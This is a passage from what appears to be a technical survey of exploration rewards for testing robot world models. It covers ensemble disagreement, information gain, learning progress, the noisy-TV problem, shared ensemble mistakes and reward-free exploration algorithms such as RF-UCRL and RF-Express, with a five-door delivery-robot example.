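Plan2Explore, Sekar and colleagues' agent, applies this kind of planning to camera images. It starts with a few episodes of random actions, then repeats the following steps.

1. Train the world model on all the data collected so far. It learns to encode each image into an embedding (a list of 1,024 numbers), to infer a latent state and to predict how the latent state changes.
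2. Train an ensemble of five small networks on the same data. Each takes a latent state and an action and predicts the embedding of the next image.
3. Train an exploration policy on rollouts imagined by the world model, using Dreamer's method. The reward at each imagined step is the variance of the five predictions.
4. Run the policy in the real environment and add the new episodes to the data.
5. Return to the first step.

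With μₖ for the prediction of network k and μ̄ for the mean of the five, the reward is

D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)², with K = 5

If the networks predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 for one number in the embedding, the variance is 0.005. If they predict 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the mean is still 2, but the variance is 2.5. The policy learns to seek the second situation until retraining on the new data brings the predictions together.

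The world model generates the imagined states, and the ensemble only scores them. Disagreement therefore measures the uncertainty of the ensemble's five networks, not the error of the world model that the deployed planner will use. The ensemble and the world model are likely to be uncertain in similar places because they learn from the same data. But a fault specific to the world model, such as one in how it carries information across many steps, may not cause any disagreement in the ensemble.

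### Why variance approximates information gain

Sekar and colleagues derive their reward from the expected information gain about w, the parameters of the ideal predictor. With h for the next image embedding, the gain is

I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

H(h | s, a) is the total uncertainty about the next embedding when the agent does not know which predictor is right. H(h | w, s, a) is the uncertainty that would remain on average if it did know, which is irreducible noise. Subtracting the second from the first gives the reducible uncertainty.

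Suppose each of the five networks predicts a bell curve with its own mean μₖ and the same fixed variance σ². A bell curve's entropy depends only on its variance, so for an embedding of d numbers the noise term is (d/2) ln(2πeσ²) for every state and action. Because this term is constant, the planner prefers the same actions whether it maximises the information gain or the total uncertainty.

The total uncertainty is the entropy of a mixture of five bell curves. This entropy has no closed-form formula, but it grows as the means move apart and the curves overlap less, so Sekar and colleagues use the variance of the means instead.

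We can check how close this replacement is in one dimension. If the candidate means themselves follow a bell curve with variance v, the expected gain is exactly

½ log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits

The information gain rises with v, so for a single step it ranks the options in the same order as the variance does if the noise is equal everywhere. If v equals σ², the gain is 0.5 bits. If the true noise variance is nine times larger, the gain is only 0.08 bits, but the variance reward stays the same. Sekar and colleagues argue that their method still applies when noise varies, because it then measures information about the average outcome.

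The two rewards also differ when a planner adds them over several steps. A disagreement of v = 100σ² gives 100 times the variance reward of v = σ², but only about seven times the information. The variance reward therefore favours plans with one extreme disagreement over plans with many moderate ones.

A small ensemble limits the information further. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, point out that an agent with M models is only learning which one is right, so it can gain at most log M bits in total. For five models this is 2.3 bits, while the variance has no upper limit.

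### Learning progress

Learning progress is the fall in error when the model trains on what it has just observed. Let e(s, a | θ) be the prediction error of a model with parameters θ, and let θₜ and θₜ₊₁ be the parameters before and after one training step. In the notation of Bhaskara and Wang, the reward is

r = e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ) − e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ₊₁)

The agent needs the true next state and an update of the model to compute the reward. The reward leads the agent toward transitions that the model is currently learning, and away from those it already predicts well or cannot learn to predict better.

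Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. The change in a model's error on one transition after an update is a noisy measure, and an update that reduces that error may make predictions worse on other transitions. In his 2006 framework, Schmidhuber recommends testing the old and new models on the agent's entire history, but this requires more and more computation as the history grows.

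Newer methods estimate one of the two errors instead of measuring both. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) trains a second network to predict what the previous model's error would have been, then subtracts the current model's error from that prediction. Bhaskara and Wang train a network, which they call a critic, to predict the level at which the error on each transition will eventually settle. The reward is the current error minus this predicted level. If the predicted level is zero everywhere, the reward is the same as the 1990 reward, and if it is the error after a single update, the reward is learning progress.

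The predicted floor includes random noise and any error that the model is too small or too poorly trained to remove. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an efficient use of limited capacity, which is reasonable during training but a drawback for a tester. If the delivery robot's model can never learn to recognise glass doors, this reward will steer the search away from them, but the deployed robot will still drive into them.

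*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses the world model's estimated error to choose training environments. One version favours environments where the error is highest, and the other favours those where it is falling fastest. By default, Plan2Explore then explores the chosen environment.

### Planned and retrospective novelty

An agent with a retrospective reward learns that a state was novel only after reaching it. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the storeroom entrance and makes a large prediction error. It receives a reward and learns to go back. Meanwhile, the model learns what the entrance looks like, so returning is no longer informative. Shyam and colleagues call this problem over-commitment, because the agent has to unlearn each habit once the novelty has gone.

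A planner with a disagreement reward can instead imagine driving through the entrance and turning left behind the shelves. If the ensemble's predictions disagree about what happens there, the planner can send the robot straight to a place it has never seen. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021), which trains its explorer on the same kind of reward, argues for imagined rollouts because they can contain situations missing from the agent's recorded experience.

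Shyam and colleagues compared MAX, which plans for novelty, with two methods that do not. They used a chain of 50 states and randomly swapped the effects of "left" and "right" in about half of them. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while the other two methods had tried 40 per cent after 60 episodes. Those two methods also balanced exploration against a task reward, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to them.

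A second test, with a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, comes closer to isolating the effect of planning. One comparison agent used the same divergence as MAX but learned retrospectively, only from experience it had already collected. MAX reached the far end of the maze in 40 episodes, when this agent and another retrospective one were about halfway. Sekar and colleagues similarly limited an agent to planning one step beyond its recorded data, and it also did worse than the full Plan2Explore.

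Planning also has a weakness, because the agent can only aim for outcomes that its model predicts. If the model predicts with certainty that the storeroom is locked, every simulated trip ends at the door, and the planner has no reason to try the handle unless the ensemble's predictions disagree. An agent that moves partly at random might open the door by accident, and it would then receive a retrospective reward for the prediction error.

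### What each reward can detect before the outcome

| Reward | What the agent needs | Can it score an imagined step? | Where it sends the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised prediction error | The true next state | No, unless it learns to predict the error | Transitions that have surprised the model, including random ones |
| Disagreement | Several models trained on the same experience | Yes | States and actions with too little data to make the models agree |
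| Expected information gain | A distribution over models, with an estimate of noise | Yes | Experiments that would rule out some of the models |
| Learning progress | The true next state and an update of the model | No, unless it learns to predict the progress | Transitions that the model is currently learning |

Before the outcome is observed, disagreement and expected information gain can show where there is too little data to determine a prediction, but they cannot detect a mistake that all the models share. If every model predicts that the robot can drive through the glass door, both rewards are zero there, while the realised error is large as soon as the robot hits the glass.

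The agent can also train a network to forecast its world model's error or progress, as Schmidhuber did, and give that forecast to a planner. The forecast extrapolates from past prediction errors, so it is least reliable in states the agent has never visited.

Fewer of these rewards work when the world model is frozen. Learning progress is zero everywhere because the parameters do not change. Realised error still works if the tester can run the agent. To use disagreement, the tester has to train an ensemble, preferably on the original training data, which the model's developer may not have released. An ensemble trained on the tester's own data will show where those data are sparse instead of where the developer's were.

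None of the four formulas contains the task reward or the model's value function V̂. A planner can therefore earn as much for finding a mistake about the colour of a wall as for finding one about a door, although some versions of information gain count only information relevant to a chosen target.

### Planners that exploit the error reward

The optimizer's curse also applies to error rewards, so when a planner picks the plan with the highest disagreement, that disagreement will tend to overstate the model's real error.

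Long imagined rollouts can make this worse. The world model may drift into latent states that no real camera image would produce. The ensemble has no data there, and its members can disagree widely. A planner could earn a large imagined reward by aiming for such a state, but the real agent would end up somewhere else. Retraining on data from the state it actually reached might do little to reduce the disagreement at the imagined one, so the planner could aim for the imagined state again. Shyam and colleagues chose a policy-learning method that keeps some randomness in the agent's actions, partly because they expected this to hinder such exploitation.

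Disagreement also depends on the size of the ensemble. In *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), MAX with 16 or more models explored better than a rival method based on a discriminator network, but MAX with only a few models explored significantly worse than the rival. Running the 32 models normally used in the comparison becomes impractical if each is a large vision network that fills a graphics processor. This is one reason Plan2Explore uses an ensemble of five small networks on top of a single world model.

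Even an accurate estimate can mislead a planner if it can collect the same reward twice. Joseph and colleagues note that Plan2Explore scores each imagined step separately, so a rollout can spend all of its steps at one uncertain junction in a maze and receive the full reward every time. In reality, the first visit would already provide much of the information. They avoid this by conditioning each step's information gain on the earlier steps of the rollout:

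I(w; s₁, …, s_T | data) = Σₜ I(w; sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, data)

Their approximation gives a step less reward if the ensemble members disagree in the same pattern as they did earlier in the rollout. With the same ensemble, this changed where the agent went. In a simulated building with a series of rooms, the agent completed the task about ten times as often as Plan2Explore over the course of training. The advantage was less clear on a task with locked doors, where the methods' confidence intervals overlapped by the end.

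A tester can avoid false findings by using disagreement only to choose where the agent goes, and by counting an error only when the real outcome contradicts the world model's prediction. The agent still spends trials on phantom states, and the tester misses any error the agent doesn't encounter along the way.

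## How a search for errors ends up on errors that do not matter

Even when every error a search finds is real, few may affect the deployed planner. The search can spend its trials on randomness that no model could predict, on details irrelevant to the task, or on places that a reward-seeking planner would never approach. It can also miss a serious error because all the models in its ensemble make the same mistake.

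### Five doors

An invented example contains all four problems. A delivery robot stands in a hall with five doors and goes through one on each trip. The first leads to a corridor, the usual route, which the robot's world model predicts correctly. The second leads to a screen showing static. The third leads to a storeroom full of boxes that the robot has hardly ever seen and that no delivery depends on. The fourth leads to a bridge that the model predicts is open, but it is closed halfway across. The fifth is a hatch that the model predicts is locked, but it is open and leads straight to the destination.

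| Door | Predicted return | True return | Predicted minus true | Prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Storeroom | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Bridge | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Hatch | 0.1 | 0.95 | −0.85 | 0.85 | 0.3 |

The robot can compute the predicted return and the disagreement before it leaves the hall. It must go through a door to measure the true return and the prediction error, but we assume for now that each planner has the values in the column it maximises.

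The task planner takes the bridge, which has the highest predicted return, but earns 0.2, when the corridor would have earned 0.6. A planner that seeks prediction error goes to the screen, and one that seeks disagreement goes to the storeroom. If the reward is the absolute error in the predicted return, the planner goes to the hatch, where the model is off by 0.85. The only other planner that takes the bridge is the one rewarded for predicted minus true return. The example exaggerates the differences, and in a real building several of these planners might go to the same place.

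### The noisy television

The screen is a case of the noisy-television problem, a name that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* traces to work by Burda and colleagues in 2018. An agent rewarded for prediction error finds a source of randomness and stays there, because its model never learns to predict the next observation, so the reward never falls. The noise may already be present, like a television left on, or the agent may trigger it, like pressing a button on a remote control.

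A large error on static does not necessarily mean the model is faulty. If the model predicts the average brightness of each pixel, no other single prediction would do better on average. The static also does not affect the robot's return, so it adds nothing to the gap between predicted and true return.

Bhaskara and Wang measured how badly noise can distort what an agent learns. Their environment is a 30 × 30 grid in which every cell displays 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern, while cells in the other half show a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts on the border between the halves and trains a model to predict the pattern from the cell's position. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's error on the half with fixed patterns and averaged it over five runs.

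| What the agent is rewarded for | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting rarely seen cells | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus a learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error had therefore learned almost nothing about the learnable half. Within a few thousand steps, it was spending all its time in the noise.

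The learned noise level comes from the critic, the network that predicts the level at which the error on each transition will settle. By step 400, its estimate for the noisy cells was within 5 per cent of the true value, long before the world model had finished learning. The agent using this estimate spent 71 per cent of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43 per cent for an agent moving at random. Random moves are hard to beat here because the grid has no obstacles, and they would probably do much worse in a maze.

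*Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested its own version of learning progress on images of handwritten digits. One starting image, a 0, always led to itself, while the other, a 1, led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 steps. A rival method that subtracts a learned estimate of the noise needed about 400 steps, and until then it gave the two transitions different rewards. In a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states, the learning-progress method visited more states than any other method when a wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing idle replaced the camera image with a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, a novelty-based method visited the most states.

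The same paper also tested disagreement, on a task where a car must drive up a hill. The noisy version of the task adds an action that freezes the car and returns a random observation.

| Reward | States covered without noise | States covered with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error in features that reveal the agent's action | 91% | 13% |
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |

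The collapse in the middle row occurs because the noise appears only after a particular action. That encoder ignores whatever doesn't help it infer the action, but this noise helps a great deal, so the encoder keeps it. Learning progress has a less certain advantage over disagreement under noise, because its five runs varied by more than the difference between the two methods, and disagreement covered considerably more without noise.

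### Is disagreement immune to noise?

In theory, an ensemble stops disagreeing about noise once it has enough data. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, explain that members trained on the same noise converge on the same average, so their disagreement shrinks while the realised error stays high. But an agent with a limited number of trials can waste many of them before the disagreement becomes negligible. If the noise has a variance of 1 and each member predicts the average outcome in its own random sample of N visits, the variance among their predictions is about 1/N, which is 0.05 after 20 visits and 0.01 after 100.

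Joseph and colleagues tested this with noise that the agent triggers itself. In two of their grid worlds, the "drop" action, which has no use in the task, repainted the floor in random colours. In a third, it changed the colour of an orb. In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, the walls changed colour whenever one of the action's components exceeded a threshold. An agent could therefore keep producing new images without going anywhere.

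In the grid worlds, the agents without an ensemble almost never completed the task, while Plan2Explore and CIG, which discounts repeated disagreement within a rollout, still completed it. Joseph and colleagues describe both methods as immune to the noise by construction. But in the robot maze, the distractor noticeably reduced Plan2Explore's coverage, and CIG kept nearly all of its coverage. One likely reason is that each repainting contains colours the networks haven't seen, so they extrapolate differently from one another even though there is nothing to learn.

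Some measures called disagreement offer even less protection. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) samples several random futures from a single model, treats them as an ensemble and rewards their spread. If the environment is random and the model captures that randomness accurately, the futures will differ no matter how much data the model is trained on.

Exact expected information gain is zero for pure noise, but agents have to approximate it. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) uses a grid world with slippery ice, where moves have random outcomes, and lava, which ends the episode. The first agent counted the outcomes of its moves and computed the expected gain from those counts. It discovered more of the grid than agents with other rewards, but it kept returning to the ice and sliding into the lava. Estimating the odds on ice takes many visits, whereas one visit to ordinary floor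 is almost enough to predict what a move there will do.

Their second agent used Dreamer and a different reward formula, which compared the latent state predicted before each new image with the one inferred after it. If a wall moves at random, each image contains unpredictable information, so this reward stays high even when the model has learned the exact probabilities. The agent became fixated on the moving walls and rarely reached the goal. This formula measures information about the present state instead of information about how the world works, which the exact version measures.

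Mantiuk and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a reward for empowerment, which is high where the agent's actions reliably determine what happens next. This gave the first agent a better ratio of discovered states to deaths, but the benefit was weaker in the Dreamer agent. Furutanpey and Dustdar subtracted a penalty for randomness from the information gain, though they tested this on only two small grids. A third approach bases the reward on a learned representation of how states follow each other in time. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that its agent covered an entire 256 × 256 grid despite a noisy region.

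With these remedies, the search can miss errors that matter, because some random outcomes affect the task. Suppose the robot slides left or right at random on a wet floor, and its model predicts the average, straight ahead. More data will not remove this error unless the model can represent both outcomes, so a reward that filters out noise will steer the search away from it. If the floor is beside a staircase, the deployed robot may fall down the stairs.

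### Details that change nothing

The robot can learn to predict the storeroom, so noise filters do not stop a search from going there. Disagreement and learning progress are both high among the boxes, as they should be if the aim is to learn everything about the building, but what the robot learns there will not change any delivery plan.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, isolated this effect in an 8 × 8 grid where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six do not, such as a colour and the positions of two distractors. The researchers started from the true dynamics and added noise to one group or the other. Two of the resulting models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner succeeded in 97 per cent of trials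 with the model that had noise in the irrelevant numbers, the same as with perfect dynamics, but in 37 per cent with the model that had noise in the relevant ones.

Across 55 models, success was only weakly related to total error (rank correlation −0.25) but strongly related to error in the relevant numbers (−0.84). Part of this result follows from the setup, because the planner evaluated predicted states with a table of exact values that uses only the relevant numbers. Still, a search rewarded for total error would score the two models in the matched pair as equally faulty.

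Whether an error matters also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues defined a second task in the same grid, in which the colour determines which of two goals is active and the other goal becomes a hazard. Errors in the colour, which were harmless in the first task, could now be fatal, and the ranking of the models reversed. They also tried to estimate from a learned model which numbers matter, but reported a negative result. A tester who doesn't know the future tasks therefore has no safe way to decide which details to ignore.

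An error that affects all candidate plans equally doesn't change which plan the planner chooses, and such errors are common. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) divided the error in predicted latent states into a part shared by all candidate actions and a part that differs between them. The shared part dominated in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task.

*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* shows that training can lower prediction error without improving plan selection if it mostly removes the part of the error common to all candidates. Continued training lowered prediction error by 23 per cent for both DINO-WM on PushT and LeWM on Cube. On PushT, this closed half of the gap between the plans the model selected before and those it would have selected with perfect predictions. On Cube, the retrained model selected a different plan in 80 per cent of cases,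 but only 13 per cent of the choices improved and 16 per cent got worse. Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, improvements in selection correlated more strongly with the fall in the error that can reorder candidates (rank correlation 0.82) than with the fall in prediction error (0.61).

The obvious remedy is to measure each error by how much it changes the value of a state or the ranking of plans. Both measures require a task, and the usual error rewards were designed to work without one. Retraining also helps, because the storeroom stops earning the robot a reward once the models have learned it. In a large building, though, the robot may run out of trials before the models have learned every storeroom.

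### Places the task planner avoids

The model's error about the hatch is pessimistic. If the model is deployed uncorrected, the planner will never try the hatch, so the robot will miss the chance to earn 0.95, but the error cannot make any of its plans fail.

A search can also find errors about places that the planner is right to avoid. The model may be badly wrong about how the robot would tumble down a staircase and still correctly predict that the fall would ruin the delivery. The first agent of Mantiuk and colleagues shows how an error reward can lead to such places, since an agent with a destination has no reason to enter the lava. But their experiment does not measure the model's errors there. Researchers seldom seem to report whether an error makes a plan look better or worse than it is, so it is hard to say how much of a typical search is devoted to pessimistic errors.

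A tester can avoid the hatch by rewarding only optimistic errors, as the planner that seeks predicted minus true return does. But the true return is unknown until the robot has carried out the plan. A tester would also be unwise to discard pessimistic errors. The single fault in the Wall model, for example, made it underrate some plans and overrate others. Someone who dismissed the underrated plans as harmless would have missed the cause of the failures.

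### Mistakes that all the models share

The bridge shows the opposite problem, because here the error matters and the search does not notice it. Write the error of ensemble member k as b + eₖ, where b is the mistake common to all members and eₖ is its own. Disagreement depends on how far each prediction is from the average prediction, and in that difference the common mistake cancels:

(b + eₖ) − (b + ē) = eₖ − ē

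where ē is the average of the individual mistakes. The shared mistake can be as large as you like without changing the disagreement at all.

Ensemble members can easily share mistakes, because they usually learn from the same data with the same objective, and often have the same architecture. The members in Joseph and colleagues' ensemble differ only in their random starting weights. If the robot recorded the bridge only before it closed, every member will predict that the bridge is open. Similarly, any ensemble trained on the mislabelled Wall data would learn to underestimate movement.

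Furutanpey and Dustdar report an extreme case, in which the ensemble predicts returns instead of next states. Its members learn from shared targets, and their disagreement fell to about 10⁻⁷, so the researchers relied on visit counts to reward novelty.

Averaging the members, like comparing them, does not remove the mistakes they share. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* scored each candidate plan by the consensus of three trained versions of a model, with a penalty for disagreement. On one Cube problem, each version alone chose a failing plan, while the consensus chose one that left the cube 1.6 cm from its goal. Averaging had reduced the individual mistakes that misled the separate versions. Over many problems the gains were smaller. The consensus chose better plans than single versions in 12 of 18 combinations, and it raised success on PushT from 89.6 to 92.0 per cent.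 The gain was larger when the versions' mistakes were more diverse, as one would expect if averaging leaves shared mistakes in place.

Disagreement seems to track the real error less well in unfamiliar situations. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) trained one model design from five random starting points. Disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.68 on data from a policy performing the task, but only 0.03 on data from random actions. The correlation weakened when either the starting situation or the actions were unfamiliar. This is a problem for a search that uses disagreement to reach unfamiliar situations, because the signal becomes unreliable there.

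*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a published world model for a robot. Disagreement tracked error even between predictions equally far into the future, with a correlation of at least 0.58 in all five checks, so the link was not just due to both growing over a long rollout. However, the results cover ten episodes, and a good correlation does not rule out an important shared mistake. For example, in the five-door table, the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error is 0.6, yet the bridge has almost as large an error as the storeroom with 1/35 as much disagreement.

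Ensemble members with different architectures, training methods or data should share fewer mistakes, but these changes do not help if the mistake is in a recording that all the members use. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* ranked errors better by combining disagreement with a measure of how far a situation is from the training data. The combined measure would not help with the bridge either if the robot has crossed it many times. The most direct remedy is to carry out some of the plans the task planner rates highest and compare the outcomes with the predictions, because real outcomes expose shared mistakes as readily as any others.

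### What retraining changes

Suppose the robot retrains its models after every trip, and one visit is enough to correct their errors about any door it can learn to predict. The planner that seeks prediction error still leaves those errors uncorrected, because it sends the robot to the screen every time.

The disagreement seeker visits the storeroom first (disagreement 0.7) and then the hatch (0.3). The screen then has more disagreement (0.05) than the bridge (0.02), so the planner goes to the screen next. If disagreement about the static falls as 1/N, a value of 0.05 corresponds to 20 past observations, and it takes about 30 more visits to reach 0.02. The planner goes to the bridge, the last of the four doors with errors, only after those visits.

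By this time, the error about the bridge no longer mattered, because correcting the error about the hatch had changed the robot's plan. After the robot visited the hatch, the model's predicted return for the hatch rose from 0.1 to 0.95, above the 0.9 it still predicted for the bridge. The task planner therefore switched to the hatch, and its true return rose from 0.2 to 0.95. The error about the bridge remained and would matter again if someone locked the hatch.

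The planner that seeks predicted minus true return gets a worse result in this case. It goes straight to the bridge, and the visit corrects the model's predicted return there to 0.2. The task planner then moves to the corridor and earns 0.6. No optimistic errors remain for the search to find, so the hatch stays undiscovered. A planner that seeks absolute errors in the return would correct the hatch and then the bridge in two trips, if it somehow knew the true returns beforehand.

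An error that is irrelevant to the current model can still be worth finding and correcting if the developer intends to retrain, because the new planner may take a route where the error matters.

### What a frozen model changes

If the tester leaves the model unchanged, the predicted return of the hatch stays at 0.1, so the task planner keeps taking the bridge whatever the search finds. The disagreement seeker also returns to the storeroom on every trip.

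The tester can force it to diversify by excluding each door once its error is on record. The searches then proceed in this order:

| Reward | Order of doors |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | Screen, hatch, storeroom, bridge |
| Disagreement | Storeroom, hatch, screen, bridge |
| Absolute error in the return | Hatch, bridge |
| Predicted minus true return | Bridge |

After three trips, the first two searches have each found three of the four doors with prediction errors. But they have found none of the errors that a deployed planner would run into, so their error recall (the share of those errors found) is still zero. With only five doors, a fourth trip is enough to find the remaining error. In a building with thousands of doors, a search may use up its whole budget on larger errors that the deployed planner never runs into.

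Excluding what the search has already found is also harder when states can't be listed in a table, because positions and images vary continuously. The tester has to decide how different two states must be to count as separate findings. If the required difference is too small, the search will report the same storeroom from many slightly different angles. If it is too large, excluding the storeroom may also exclude the entrance to the bridge.

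## When a search for errors provably covers every reward-seeking policy

In theory, a search can avoid the failures in the five-door hall. If an environment has finitely many states, an agent that never sees a task reward can explore it thoroughly enough for its model to predict the return of every policy on every task, to whatever accuracy the developer chooses. Researchers call this reward-free exploration. It is the strongest case for searching by error, and its proofs show how much exploration such a search needs and what assumptions it requires.

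### Exploring before the task is known

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem into two phases. During exploration, the agent runs episodes of H steps in an environment with S states and A actions, recording what happens but receiving no reward. Then someone specifies a reward function that gives between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent must compute a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible, without running any more episodes. The same data must work for every reward function, including one that an adversary picks.

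An explorer can't learn about every state equally well, because some are almost impossible to reach. Jin and colleagues therefore call a state δ-significant at step h if at least one policy reaches it at that step with probability δ or more. The other states have little effect on any policy's return. At each step, a policy has a probability of at most Sδ of being in one of them, and a wrong prediction there changes the return by at most H. Over H steps, their total effect is at most H²Sδ, and setting δ = ε/(2SH²) limits this to ε/2. In a running example with 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.2 (1 per cent of the highest possible return), δ is 1 in 400,000.

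The main result concerns the coverage ratio, which is how often a policy visits a state and action, divided by how often the explorer does. Write P(s, a) for the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, and μ(s, a) for the same probability during exploration. With high probability, the algorithm achieves

P(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ 2SAH

for every policy, every action and every δ-significant state. It works as follows.

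1. For each state s and step h, invent a reward that pays 1 for being in s at step h and nothing otherwise.
2. Train on that reward with an existing learning algorithm, EULER, and save every policy it tries.
3. Change these policies so that they choose at random among the A actions when they are in s at step h.
4. Collect the data by repeatedly picking one of the saved policies at random and running it for an episode.

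The bound includes a factor of 2 because the policies saved for a significant state reach it, on average, at least half as often as the best possible policy would. The factor A comes from choosing the action at random. The factor SH arises because the agent divides its episodes among SH sets of policies, only one of which aims for any given state and step.

In the running example, the bound is 20,000. For comparison, suppose a robot can get through a maze only by choosing the one right action out of five at each of 20 steps. A robot that acts at random succeeds on average once in 5²⁰ episodes, so the coverage ratio for a policy that always chooses the right action is about 95 trillion.

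This algorithm seeks out states using invented rewards that do not involve the model's predictions, so it would visit the same states even if the model were perfect. A tester can still use it to find errors in a frozen model. At any step, the model's average error under the deployed policy is at most 2SAH times its average error on the exploration data, apart from a small contribution from the insignificant states.

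### RF-UCRL, a planner that seeks its own errors

*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for an agent that does seek errors. Its algorithm, RF-UCRL, adapts Fiechter's 1994 algorithm for learning a single task. The agent's world model is a table of counts. If the agent has taken action a in state s n times at step h, the estimated probability p̂(s′ | s, a) is the fraction of those times that s′ came next.

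From the counts, RF-UCRL computes an upper bound E on how wrong the model's predicted return can be. It starts from E = 0 after the last step and works backwards. Without discounting, the bound at step h is

E_h(s, a) = min{ H − h, (H − h)√(2β/n) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) · max_b E_{h+1}(s′, b) }

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The term with the square root covers a wrong prediction of the next state. It shrinks as n grows, and the factor H − h is the most reward that the agent could still earn or lose afterwards. The sum adds the errors the agent could run into later, averaged over the futures that the model predicts and assuming that it always takes the action with the largest bound. The cap of H − h applies because no prediction of the remaining return can be off by more than that. The quantity β sets the safety margin:

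β = log(2SAH/q) + (S − 1) log(e(1 + n/(S − 1)))

where q is the probability of failure that the developer accepts.

The agent then follows the policy that takes the action with the largest E in every state. After each episode, it updates the counts and recomputes the bounds, stopping when the largest bound at the start state is ε/2 or less. RF-UCRL is an error-seeking planner in the full sense because it optimises an error reward over futures predicted by the model whose errors it is looking for.

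The margins are wide. In the running example with q = 0.1, the bound stays at its cap for roughly the first 600 visits to a state and action. After 10,000 visits with 10 steps left, the square-root term is still 3.4 out of a possible 10.

### Why the bound holds for any policy and any reward

The proof shows by induction that, for any policy and any reward function, E is at least as large as the error in the predicted return.

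1. After the last step there is no reward left to predict, so both the error and E are zero.
2. Assume that the bound holds at step h + 1. The error at step h has two parts, as in the reverse form of the return-gap identity. One comes from the difference between the estimated and true probabilities of the next state, weighted by the true value of that state. The other is the error at step h + 1, averaged over the next states that the model predicts.
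3. No value after step h exceeds H − h. With probability at least 1 − q, the estimated and true probabilities differ by at most √(2β/n) in total, for every state, action and step and throughout the search. The immediate part is therefore at most (H − h)√(2β/n).
4. By assumption, the later part is at most the average of E for the action that the policy takes next. Replacing that action with the one that has the largest E can only increase the total, which is now exactly the formula for E at step h.

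E depends on neither the policy nor the reward, because the proof replaces the policy's action with the worst action and every value with the largest possible value.

The search also has to end. As long as it continues, each policy it runs has a start bound above ε/2, so over T episodes these bounds add up to more than Tε/2. But each visit shrinks the square-root term, and Kaufmann and colleagues show that the total cannot grow much faster than √T. Tε/2 would eventually exceed that total, so the search must stop within roughly H⁴S²A/ε² episodes for a fixed failure probability.

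This planner does not get stuck on noise, because the bound on a screen of static falls with the number of visits, as it does elsewhere. The planner still seeks out the storeroom, and it should, since some reward function might depend on what is in there.

### Where the two planners go

Kaufmann and colleagues compared the two objectives in a small test. The agent starts in the middle of a row of 31 states and moves left or right, with a 10 per cent chance of going the wrong way. The only reward is at the right-hand end. RF-UCRL explored the whole row. BPI-UCRL, a related planner that observes the task reward and seeks it while exploring, concentrated on the part near the reward. An agent that moved at random did not reach either end.

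BPI-UCRL was the first agent to estimate the best possible return accurately, and it met its stopping rule much earlier than RF-UCRL. RF-UCRL, the error-seeking planner, thus covered the states that the reward-seeking BPI-UCRL visited, but spent many of its episodes on the half of the row that is never used in this task. RF-UCRL did almost as well as an agent that could sample any transition it chose. The tested version leaves out the cap, since omitting it worked better in practice and keeps the bound valid.

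### RF-Express and the tight bounds

Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, reduced the cost by a factor of H with an algorithm called RF-Express. It bounds the error in the predicted return only at the start state, where the guarantee needs it. It also replaces the 1/√n term with one proportional to 1/n. With a slightly different β, the planner maximises

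W_h(s, a) = min{ H, 15H²β/n + (1 + 1/H) Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) · max_b W_{h+1}(s′, b) }

and the error in any policy's predicted return is at most 3e√W + W, where W is the largest value at the start state. The agent stops when this expression is ε/2 or less.

RF-Express uses a reward that shrinks as 1/n, although statistical errors usually shrink as 1/√n. This works because the reward bounds the squared error, and the final expression takes the square root. Quadrupling the visits to a state and action quarters a 1/n reward but only halves a 1/√n reward, so RF-Express tries more alternatives before it returns to the same place. Ménard and colleagues also show what the planner is searching for: apart from the cap, W bounds a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution over whole episodes and the real one, for the policy where this divergence is largest.

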